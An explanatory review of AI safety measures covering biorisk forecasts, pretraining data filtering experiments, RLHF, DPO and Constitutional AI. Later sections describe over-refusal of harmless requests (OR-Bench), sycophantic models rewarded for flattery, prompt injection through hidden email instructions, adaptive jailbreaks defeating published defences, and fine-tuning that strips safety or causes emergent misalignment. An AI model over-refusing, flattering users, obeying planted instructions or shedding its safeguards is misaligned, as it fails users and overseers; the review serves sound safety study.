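The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, gives the median expert's forecast for three situations:

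- With no special assumptions, the annual risk is 0.3 percent, or about 1 in 330.
- If AI enables half of all non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus, the risk is 1.25 percent, or 1 in 80.
- If AI does so but the safeguards are in place, the risk is 0.4 percent, or 1 in 250.

The safeguards would therefore remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about nine-tenths of the increase, and cut the total risk in that scenario by about two-thirds. The three medians come from separate answers, so no single expert necessarily gave all three values.

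Under the package, developers of the most advanced models would have to keep the parameters closed and protect their models against jailbreaks. Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic nucleic acids, the DNA and RNA that a person could use to build a virus, to screen their customers and check orders for anything suspicious.

Screening can stop someone who has good instructions but lacks the material, whether the instructions came from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. It is therefore not an AI safeguard, and it could prevent an attack even after every filter had failed. The forecast of 0.4 percent covers the whole package, so it doesn't show how much screening and the protection against jailbreaks each contribute. A provider cannot cite it as evidence for its own filters.

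The estimate also depends on the closed-model requirement, since the same filters would probably prevent fewer epidemics if attackers could switch to equally capable open-weight models. The forecast assumes that the measures exist, so it doesn't show whether developers can build protection that withstands a determined attacker.

Experts in the Delphi study expected pragmatic efforts to cut the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by a little over two-fifths, compared with about two-thirds for the epidemic. These estimates do not contradict each other, because they are based on different definitions of "mitigation" and cover different risks. The biological package was specific, legally binding and directed at known steps in an attack. The Delphi category also included autonomous weapons and cyberattacks by states, which checks on DNA orders would not stop.

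### How far to trust the forecasts

Most experts in the biological study expected these capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but some arrived sooner. One was matching a top-performing team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that come up in laboratory experiments. Working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level by April 2025. The median expert had put the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.5 percent if AI did so.

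This error concerns the pace of AI progress, and an expert can misjudge that and still be right about what safeguards would achieve. It makes the question about safeguards more urgent than participants thought when they answered it. But the mitigation scenario assumed that AI would enable half of all non-experts to make a virus, which is still well beyond passing a written test.

In mid-2025, Active Site ran a randomised controlled trial on whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that superforecasters predicted the trial's results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

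Being a specialist, then, did not make someone a better forecaster. This matters less than it might for the original biological study, because the superforecasters and experts gave similar answers about the danger from new AI capabilities, and both thought safeguards could reduce the risk substantially. The two groups could still be making the same mistake, and no outcome in the trial tested their beliefs about closed models, jailbreaks or DNA screening.

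Participants in the later study also predicted that the likelihood of an outbreak would double if a future trial found that language models improved laboratory performance fivefold. They thought the risk would rise less than performance because causing an epidemic takes more than laboratory skill. By the same reasoning, a filter that halves the help a model gives in the laboratory might reduce the chance of an epidemic by much less than half.

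### Why syntheses and counts are not ratings

Policymakers also draw on documents that compile research or recommendations from many sources. One example is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues, which synthesises evidence from existing studies. Such a synthesis can include conclusions about a safeguard's weaknesses without asking a panel to rate it. Saeri and colleagues cite the report for the view that resilience to AI risks needs coordinated action by many parties. That view concerns how to organise protection and does not rank filters, fine-tuning and unlearning.

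For the AI Risk Repository at MIT, Slattery and colleagues collected 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and sorted most of them into 24 groups, which Saeri and colleagues then used in their Delphi study. The collection helps researchers avoid overlooking a risk. The number of entries in a group shows how often authors wrote about that risk, which may have little to do with its severity.

Counts of recommended mitigations have the same limitation. If forty of fifty frameworks recommend staff training and five recommend unlearning, training may be more effective, but it may also be older, cheaper or easier to describe, or later authors may have copied it from earlier ones. Respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey proposed 50 extra practices, and only two of these came from more than one person. The two were an internal review board and a "merge-and-assist" clause, under which a lab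 would join forces with a competitor in certain circumstances. A second mention is little evidence that these ideas are better than the other 48.

A useful comparison would have the same experts estimate how much each measure lowers a particular risk and how much it costs. In 2025, the Unjournal called for a follow-up to the 2023 survey with a more carefully chosen sample and more precise questions. In June 2026, Saeri and colleagues proposed a separate Delphi study to rate mitigations by effectiveness and tractability.

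## Data selection, cleaning and quality control

Data governance had 90 percent support in the AI Office's consultation. Providers may use it to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model, make its output less biased or abusive, protect personal data and copyrighted work, or get a better model from the same amount of training. The main experiments of 2025 and 2026 deal with hazardous knowledge, so they test only part of what the respondents supported.

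### Several aims under one name

Each aim requires different work. To remove weapons knowledge, a provider looks for documents on a few subjects, but personal data can appear in a document on any subject. Copyright depends on who owns a text and how they license it, which is rarely clear from the text itself. Bias often comes from gaps in the data, so a provider may have to add documents instead of deleting them. Raising quality mostly means discarding duplicates, spam and garbled pages, which providers have commercial reasons to do anyway.

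The aims can also conflict. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists cultural bias in content moderation among the difficulties of filtering. For example, if a filter misclassifies a minority's slang as abuse, it removes that group's writing and leaves the model with less of it to learn from.

Experts use the term "data governance" broadly. *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues, 2025) covers the quality, integrity and veracity of data, as well as its lineage, the record of where it came from and what has happened to it since. Cortés and colleagues want audits that go beyond data protection rules. Uuk and colleagues asked their 76 experts about "data curation", a narrower term that still included both filtering out high-risk content and making sure the data is good enough.

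This breadth may help explain the high support in the consultation. A picture agency could have supported the measure to protect copyright, an equality group to reduce bias, and a biosecurity researcher to keep virology papers out of the training data. This is an inference, because the AI Office did not ask respondents which aim they had in mind. If it is correct, many of the 90 percent who expressed support were not judging whether filtering keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model.

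### How a filter works

O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, described their filter in enough detail for readers to follow each step.

The researchers first defined what they wanted to remove, using 24,453 biology papers from the makers of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They used another 66,360 papers on general biology as examples of what to keep. A filter is unlikely to catch a kind of hazard that is missing from its examples, so this definition limits every later step.

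The next step was a first screen by simple text search, which took little compute. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 of the hazardous papers, and 6,178 terms remained after checks. The list included "filoviruses", the family that Ebola belongs to, but also "immunosuppressive therapies", which might appear in any article on organ transplants. Documents with fewer than two listed terms, about 92 percent of those for the main training stage, stayed in the data without further checks.

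A classifier then assessed the documents that the word list had flagged. The researchers trained it on about 198,000 labelled examples. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the researchers also used a language model to rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and articles, to help the classifier recognise the same knowledge elsewhere on the web.

The classifier estimates the probability that each document is hazardous, and the developer chooses a threshold for removal. O'Brien and colleagues set theirs at 0.0105, so they removed a document even if the classifier estimated only about a 1 percent chance of hazard. This removed about 5 percent of the documents in the final training stage, which contains a larger share of scientific text. A threshold of 0.5 removed only 2 percent.

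Finally, the researchers replaced the removed documents with others and trained new models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. Building and running even the most computationally demanding version of the filter added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

### What error rates mean for a billion documents

Researchers measure a filter's two kinds of error with recall, the share of hazardous documents that it removes, and precision, the share of removed documents that are hazardous. A filter that deletes everything has perfect recall but very low precision.

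Suppose a provider has a billion documents, of which one million (0.1 percent) are hazardous. Its filter removes 95 percent of the hazardous documents (its recall) and wrongly removes 5 percent of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). The filter leaves 50,000 hazardous documents in the data and removes almost 50 million harmless ones. Only about one in 54 removed documents is hazardous, a precision of 1.9 percent.

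The provider could run a second filter with the same error rates on the documents the first one flagged, and remove only those that both flag. The table assumes that the two filters make their mistakes independently.

| | Hazardous documents left in | Harmless documents thrown out | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 50,000 | 49,950,000 | 1.9% |
| Two filters in sequence | 97,500 | 2,497,500 | 26.5% |

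The second filter saves 95 percent of the harmless documents that the first would have discarded, but nearly doubles the number of hazardous ones that get through. In practice the filters' mistakes are not independent, because both are likely to misclassify the same documents, such as a paper on vaccine design. The harmless documents that are still discarded are therefore mostly about useful subjects close to the hazardous one.

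The word list that O'Brien and colleagues built had 98 percent recall and 44 percent precision on a test set that included web documents. But more than a third of the documents in their labelled collection were hazardous. The share on the open web is far smaller, so precision there would probably be much lower, as it is in the example.

### Open-weight models trained on filtered data

O'Brien and colleagues measured the filter's effect by comparing the filtered models with one trained on unfiltered data. The original WMDP biology questions were too easy to answer through shortcuts. Always picking the longest answer gave a score of 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and three language models each got more than half of the questions right when they saw only the answer options. The researchers removed the questions that all three models had answered correctly this way, about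 a third of the total. They also used a second format, in which the model never sees the four options together and the researchers check which one it assigns the highest probability. Guessing also gives 25 percent in this format.

| Filter in the main stage | Filter in the final stage | Hazard test, multiple choice | Hazard test, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
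| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did about as well as chance. On multiple-choice questions, their lead over chance was 42 to 50 percent smaller than the unfiltered model's. General ability hardly changed, although the strictest filter lowered scores by almost two percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects.

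The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge, as someone who had downloaded the model might, by fine-tuning the models on the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the parameters) and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance to relearning it. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, which matters because many companies fine-tune open-weight models for harmless purposes. Developers can also try to suppress knowledge after training, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers could consistently undo the existing techniques within several hundred steps or fewer.

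This is strong evidence that filtering is harder to undo than later fixes, but weaker evidence that it would stop a serious attacker. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and the researchers point out that anyone who can run a hundred training steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Their own attack didn't face that obstacle because they already had the papers.

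The models were also much weaker than commercial ones, and the test measured knowledge of facts. A model's score, high or low, would not prove whether it could help someone produce a weapon.

O'Brien and colleagues also added false information about biological threats to the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the hazard tests. The researchers suspected that even false text about biology had made the models better at guessing the answers.

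### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic tested filtering out material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered examples.

The researchers first compared several classifiers by F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R) and is 1 for a perfect filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large commercial model given a written description of harmful content, scored highest at 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94. Running the large model on the whole training collection would have cost too much, so they used the small one alone or combined it with other methods.

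Adding the large model as a second step made the result worse. Models trained on that data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained without any filter. This may be because the researchers tested their classifiers on documents written by a language model, which differ from real web pages. A provider that reports only its classifier's score has therefore not shown that the filter works.

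Filtering with the small classifier alone reduced harmful knowledge, lowering accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the lead over chance shrank from 8.7 to 5.8 points, which is the 33 percent reduction that Chen and colleagues report. They found no significant loss of performance in prose, code, mathematics or general knowledge at that threshold. When they filtered too aggressively, performance fell most in ordinary chemistry and biology.

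The reduction of a third is smaller than the roughly one-half that O'Brien's team reached on multiple-choice questions, but the two studies used different models, questions and filters. The unfiltered model in Anthropic's study also scored low, so the experiment is weak evidence about how filtering would affect models that would score 70 or 80 percent without it. Chen and colleagues left open how much of the lost knowledge an attacker could restore by fine-tuning.

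### Removing words instead of whole documents

A document filter has to keep or discard an entire article, even if only two sentences in it are hazardous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered only the relevant tokens, either by hiding them from the model or by letting the model read them without learning to predict them.

The researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, because their models were too small for useful tests of dangerous abilities. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted medical text. The largest model trained with individual tokens hidden did as badly as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering whole documents had a much weaker effect, matching an unfiltered model trained with about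 one-thirtieth of the computation. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering also removed less knowledge of biology than document filtering did.

The largest models trained on filtered data scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on other subjects. Models trained with token filtering gave correct free-text answers to consumers' health questions about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model.

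Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. This is encouraging for providers, whose models are far larger, but applying the result to them means extrapolating from small models and from medicine. Ordinary medical text is also easier to find in large amounts than weapons knowledge, so the researchers had plenty of examples to learn from and test on.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tests whether the same holds for biological models, which work with sequences instead of prose. Researchers trained models of several sizes on data with different levels of filtering, then measured how much computation it took to recover a lost ability. The paper cites earlier work on Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences whose developers had left certain viral genomes out of its training data. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on those genomes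 improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities, but there was no unfiltered version to compare it with, so researchers couldn't tell how much protection the filtering had given.

### What filtering leaves open

A model can use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of hazardous papers, and their models trained on filtered data answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. A model with a search tool could fetch such a text itself. The added danger is limited because a person with the same tool could read the text too, but a model can still explain it or combine it with other sources.

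This weakness can be useful when the provider keeps control of the model. The provider could give vetted virologists access to a database of sensitive papers and let everyone else use the model without it. The provider can't restrict an open-weight model this way, because anyone can supply the papers.

Filtering also works poorly when the same knowledge is both harmful and useful. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of attacking and defending computer systems, and treats as an open question whether filtering can limit a model's ability to attack without limiting its ability to defend. A model that has never read about a type of software flaw is less able to exploit it, but also less able to find and repair it.

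When a risk comes from a model's general skills, the provider may have no specific data to remove. To write persuasive disinformation, a model needs fluent prose and some idea of what its readers believe. It learns both from a large part of its data, so it could still be persuasive even if the provider deleted every manual on propaganda.

Harmful tendencies are hard to filter out for similar reasons. O'Brien and colleagues discuss experiments in which Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues (both 2025) filtered toxic and other harmful text from training data. After safety training, some of the resulting models were easier to jailbreak than models that had seen such text. O'Brien's team suspects that filtering can remove precise facts because they come from a few documents, while a model can be abusive without any special knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds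 that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

However, removing knowledge does not necessarily make a model harder to control. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, and the token-filtered models learned to do so better than the unfiltered one.

Filtering takes little computation only if the provider gets the filter right before training. A provider that finds a gap later has to train the model again or use a less durable fix. For a model at the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, another full run would take about 320 times as much computation as training one of O'Brien's models.

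*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that concentrates unwanted knowledge in particular parameters during training and then deletes those parameters. One training run gives a provider two models, from before and after the deletion, and the provider can reserve the more knowledgeable one for trusted users. The researchers tested the method by removing Spanish or Wikipedia's biology content. They expect the resulting model to be as vulnerable as one trained on filtered data when a prompt supplies the missing information.

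The method in *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) leaves hazardous sentences in the data but puts a marker before them, because hazardous and harmless science share so many words and concepts. However, the model still learns the hazardous material. Chen and colleagues had objected to earlier labelling methods for this reason, since a jailbreak might extract the knowledge.

### What the surveyed experts wrote

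Uuk and colleagues surveyed experts in 2024 and let them explain their ratings of data curation in writing. The researchers published summaries of these explanations, condensed partly with a language model, so readers cannot count how many experts held each view.

The most widely shared reason for favouring data curation was that it could reduce bias and discrimination, and some experts called it a fundamental or critical step for this. Several also expected it to help against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, mainly by removing specialised data. Later experiments support the second reason better than the first. They show that filtering can remove specialised knowledge, but the results for toxic text are mixed, and none of the main filtering experiments measured whether a model treats people more fairly.

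Some experts doubted that data curation would do much to prevent disruption of critical infrastructure or harm to democratic processes. Several found it hard to say what would count as "high-risk" content in these areas. That objection still stands, because building a filter requires examples of what to remove, and there is no obvious set of examples for harm to democracy.

Others worried about practicality, citing the vast amount of data, the labour involved and the risk of making models less capable. Experiments since then have eased much of this concern for weapons knowledge, showing that software can do most of the sorting at little extra cost and with small losses on general tests. But O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists high costs, filtering errors and lower data quality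 as obstacles for the largest datasets.

Several experts pointed out that much scientific and technical information has both good and harmful uses. One rejected the idea of "high-quality" data, because any data could be useful for some application. Several also noted that companies probably curate their data already to improve performance. If so, a legal duty to curate would add little protection unless the law specified what providers must remove.

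The most serious objection was that a model might recreate dangerous knowledge from safe data. Rathi and Radford describe a mild precedent in GPT-2, an early language model that picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists the emergence of unsafe abilities from harmless data as an open research question.

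One expert expected data curation to work better for models from the following two years than for more advanced ones. Rathi and Radford's results suggest the opposite, since filtering had a larger effect on their larger models. But they measured what the models had learned about medicine, and the expert may have been thinking of models that can infer a missing step on their own.

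## Model design and fine-tuning for trustworthy behaviour

A model trained on carefully filtered data can still invent a court ruling, rank job applicants unfairly or obey an instruction a stranger hid in a web page. Two items in the AI Office's 2024 consultation addressed such behaviour. One was model design and development for trustworthiness, which had 90 percent support according to CEPIC. The other was fine-tuning for trustworthiness and alignment, with RLHF and Constitutional AI as examples.

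### What the design item covers

The AI Office gave reliability, fairness and security as examples of trustworthiness. The copy of the form that Homo Digitalis published also lists them earlier, among the conditions that influence systemic risk. They come from recital 110 in the AI Act's explanatory introduction.

A reliable model does what its developer and users expect, even in unfamiliar situations. A fair model treats people equally well whatever group they belong to. The meaning of security is less clear, because the AI Office asked for measures "in addition to cybersecurity protection". Respondents may have thought of people manipulating a model through its inputs, rather than stolen parameters and hacked servers.

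The EU's idea of trustworthy AI covers more than model design and fine-tuning. ALLAI wanted the Code of Practice to follow 2019 guidelines in which an EU expert group said trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines list seven requirements, including transparency, accountability and environmental well-being. A provider can't build accountability into a model's parameters, because it depends on who answers for the model's mistakes.

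### Two design choices and their measured effects

Developers can make a model more reliable by changing what they reward. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that most tests encourage guessing because they score a wrong answer no worse than "I don't know". OpenAI illustrated the point with two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer | Score if a wrong answer costs a point |
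|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

The o4-mini model answered slightly more questions correctly, but it also gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The difference in wrong answers matters far more to someone who will act on them. The two models also differ in other ways, so the change in training aim may not explain the whole difference.

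A developer can also make a system more secure by keeping a user's instructions separate from text that strangers may have written. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues had a model write a plan from the user's request alone. Ordinary software then carried out the plan and controlled where the data could go, so an instruction hidden in an email could not add a step. Their system completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test of assistants that handle things like email and bank transfers, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. A dishonest email could still produce a misleading summary.

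A model that declines half of all questions may be right for a pharmacist but useless for a quiz writer. *Responsible AI for General-Purpose Systems* (2026) similarly proposes that developers define requirements for each application, grouped under control, consistency, value and veracity, and then combine several techniques. But the provider of a general-purpose model doesn't know most of those applications in advance.

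### Why trustworthiness is hard to test

A respondent can easily support an "appropriate level" of fairness, but a tester has to decide what to measure. Suppose a model screens 100 job applicants from each of two groups, and in both groups it accepts 80 percent of the qualified applicants and 20 percent of the unqualified ones.

| | Qualified applicants | Qualified and accepted | Unqualified and accepted | Share of accepted applicants who are qualified |
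|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Group B | 20 | 16 | 16 | 50% |

The model makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, so it is fair by one common definition. It is unfair by another, because an acceptance is a much weaker sign of ability in group B. The developer could apply a stricter standard to group B, but the model would then reject more of that group's qualified applicants. No design satisfies both definitions here unless the model makes no mistakes.

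In its reply to the consultation, the Actuarial Association of Europe warned that providers may never check for discrimination against groups such as autistic people or members of minority religions, because nobody thought of them.

Developers split trustworthiness into many narrower tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate headings for jailbreaks, hidden instructions, mental health conversations, invented facts, obeying restrictions and deceiving users. None of its headings on safety, robustness or alignment mentions fairness or bias, although a broader test may well cover bias. There is no agreed way to combine the results, so a regulator judging whether a model has reached an appropriate level of trustworthiness must decide, for example, how to weigh invented facts against successful jailbreaks.

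Fine-tuning is easier to assess because it is a specific procedure, and researchers can compare a model before and after it.

### RLHF step by step

A newly pre-trained model continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers usually start by fine-tuning it on good answers that people have written. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then improves the model using people's comparisons of its answers.

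Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. This is easier than marking answers out of ten, because a strict rater and a generous one can still agree on which is better.

The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score, *r*. Training adjusts the reward model to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

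The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the scores, z, into a probability. The loss is small when the reward model gives a high probability to the rater's choice.

For example, a café owner asks whether to spend her savings on a second café. Answer A points out that the rent would exceed the first café's profit, and answer B calls the plan inspiring. The rater prefers A.

| Score of A | Score of B | Difference | Predicted chance that the rater prefers A | Loss |
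|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 31% | 1.17 |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 69% | 0.37 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 80% | 0.22 |

In the first row, the reward model has the order wrong, so the loss is high and training changes the model most. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4.

Finally, the developer trains the language model to write answers that score well. The aim is to maximise the average of

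r(answer) − β log(p_new(answer) / p_old(answer))

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities of the answer under the new model and the original. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and β sets its strength.

The penalty is needed because the reward model makes mistakes. Suppose it scores answer A at 1.5 but gives 3.0 to answer C, a string of empty compliments that the original model would have written one time in a million. Raising C's probability to 50 percent multiplies it by 500,000, which has a natural logarithm of 13.1. The penalty is β times that logarithm, so with β at 0.2 it is 2.6, and C's score falls to 0.4. Raising A's probability from 5 to 50 percent brings a penalty of only 0.5, so A keeps a score of 1.0 and wins. With β at 0.02, C would score 2.7 and A about 1.5, and the model would learn to write compliments. If β is too high, the model barely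 changes.

OpenAI's first large test of the method gave good but uneven results. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should rely only on a supplied text, the fine-tuned models made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, they also produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3, but they did not do significantly better on two tests of bias.

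### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF requires a reward model and an unstable round of reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues removed both in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), using a known property of the objective above. At its optimum, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

p_old(answer) × e^(r(answer)/β)

The equation also works in reverse. If the probabilities are known, the reward must be β log(p_new/p_old), plus a constant that cancels when two answers to the same request are compared. Putting this into the loss gives a formula without a separate reward model:

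loss = −log σ(β log(p_new(preferred)/p_old(preferred)) − β log(p_new(rejected)/p_old(rejected)))

When training starts, the new and old models are identical, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted chance is 50 percent and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, with β at 0.5, the predicted chance rises to two-thirds and the loss falls to 0.41.

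Direct preference optimisation is simpler than RLHF and needs less computing power, but it depends on the same human choices. Uuk and colleagues gave both methods as examples when they asked experts about "harmlessness training".

### Constitutional AI

Human comparisons are slow to collect, and raters have to read a lot of unpleasant text. The comparisons also leave no clear record of the values behind the raters' choices. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* explains that researchers at Anthropic proposed an alternative in 2022 that uses a written set of principles. The method, which Bai and colleagues described in *Constitutional AI*, has two stages.

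In the first stage, the model criticises and revises its own answers. Suppose a landlord asks for a letter that will frighten a tenant into leaving before the lease ends, and the model writes one full of threats. The developer's software picks a principle at random from the list and prompts the model to criticise its draft against it. The model writes that the letter is intimidating and possibly illegal. When prompted to revise its answer, it declines to threaten the tenant and explains how to give lawful notice. The software can repeat these steps with different principles. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the final revisions, so that it learns to give such answers straight away.

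The second stage replaces human comparisons with AI-made ones. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a request, and a model judges which one better fits a principle. These judgements are used to train a reward model, which is then used as in RLHF. Bai and colleagues used AI judgements only for harmlessness and kept human comparisons for helpfulness. Raters found the resulting model less harmful than one trained with human feedback alone, and less evasive, because it tended to explain its objections instead of refusing without a reason.

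A developer who wants different behaviour can edit a principle and generate new comparisons, without hiring raters again. But the judging model may miss the same problems as the model it judges. For example, if neither recognises a coded insult, a principle against insults will not remove it.

### Written principles by 2026

The early principles were mostly short instructions, for example to choose the less harmful of two answers. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution of more than 20,000 words for its Claude models. It includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, but most of the text explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. Learning these reasons is meant to help a model cope better with situations that no rule covers.

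OpenAI has published its own document, the Model Spec, since 2024. It also developed deliberative alignment, a training method in which a model learns the text of the company's safety rules and reasons about them before it answers. Written principles, once a tool for making comparisons, have therefore become something the model itself learns. Developers also use them to build classifiers that serve as deployment guardrails.

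Publishing a model's constitution lets outsiders argue about its principles. The Integrity Institute, for example, recommended that Anthropic cite the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and other human rights law. But only tests can show how often a model follows its constitution.

### Harmful answers and false refusals

The leading models now make few mistakes on straightforward requests. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported that the model responded safely to more than 99 percent of clearly harmful requests and refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless ones. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and most of the requests were not disguised.

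Borderline requests are harder to handle correctly. Cui and colleagues built *OR-Bench* (2025) from harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how a poison affects the body. The models that refused the most harmful requests also tended to refuse the most harmless ones, so some of their apparent safety came from refusing anything that sounded suspicious. The rank correlation between the two refusal rates was almost 0.9, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order.

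OpenAI tried to loosen this link with GPT-5 in 2025. It had previously trained its models to decide whether to answer or refuse each request. The newer method, called safe completions, rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules. Someone who asks how much of a painkiller is dangerous can get the recommended limit and the signs of an overdose, but not advice on how to hide one.

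A new version of a model can also be easier to jailbreak than the previous one. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's review of the system card for OpenAI's late-2026 models, quotes the company as saying that it adjusted the models' refusals of high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". A provider that improves a model's abilities therefore has to test its refusals again, even if it didn't intend to change them.

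### Flattery

RLHF teaches a model to give answers that people prefer, and people often prefer to hear that they are right. Training can turn even a slight preference for flattery into a strong one. Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over an honest one 55 times out of 100. The reward model fits this best by scoring the flattering answer higher by log(55/45), or about 0.2. If the original model gave the two answers equally often, the optimal new model multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.2/β), where β is the weight on the penalty for departing from the original model. With β at 0.05, this is about 55, so the new model gives the flattering answer 98 percent of the time.

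Cheng and colleagues found signs of the same problem in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments on personal conflicts, participants rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. Training on ratings like these would push models toward more flattery.

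In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, but it had no dedicated test for flattery before release. The failure was in the choice of reward, so more of the same training would have made the flattery worse.

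Written principles can help discourage flattery, since a developer can include a rule such as "do not praise a bad plan". They help less if users' ratings are still part of the reward used in training.

### Adversarial training

Attackers look for requests that differ from the training examples. In adversarial training, a developer finds inputs that make the model misbehave, adds them to the training data with the answers it should have given, and fine-tunes the model again. The cycle then repeats with new attacks. Written as mathematics, the developer looks for the parameters that make the *worst* loss over a set of attacks as small as possible:

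minimise over parameters [ maximum over attacks of loss(parameters, attack) ]

The formula covers only attacks in the set. Researchers can define this set precisely for images, for instance as every version of a picture in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount. They cannot do this for language, because someone can make the same request in another language, as a story or over twenty messages.

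A defence can look strong against old attacks and fail against new ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences based on training, filters or prompts. For most of these, the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most. The researchers had skill and plenty of attempts, which many attackers lack. Still, a near-zero success rate is weak evidence that a defence works unless the testers adapted their attacks to it.

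In its reply to the consultation, the Actuarial Association said the greatest challenge in technical mitigation was overconfidence in the techniques. It called for regular monitoring and realistic stress tests.

### Safety lost in later fine-tuning

RLHF, direct preference optimisation and Constitutional AI all change a model's parameters through further training, so more training can undo their effects, and very little may be enough. Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft reported in 2026 that training one of OpenAI's open-weight models on a single request raised the rate at which it complied with harmful requests from 13 to 93 percent.

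Fine-tuning can also make a model less trustworthy by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. A company that fine-tunes a model on poor data could make it less trustworthy on other tasks without noticing.

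A provider can guard against this only behind an interface, by screening customers' training data and testing the altered model before anyone uses it.

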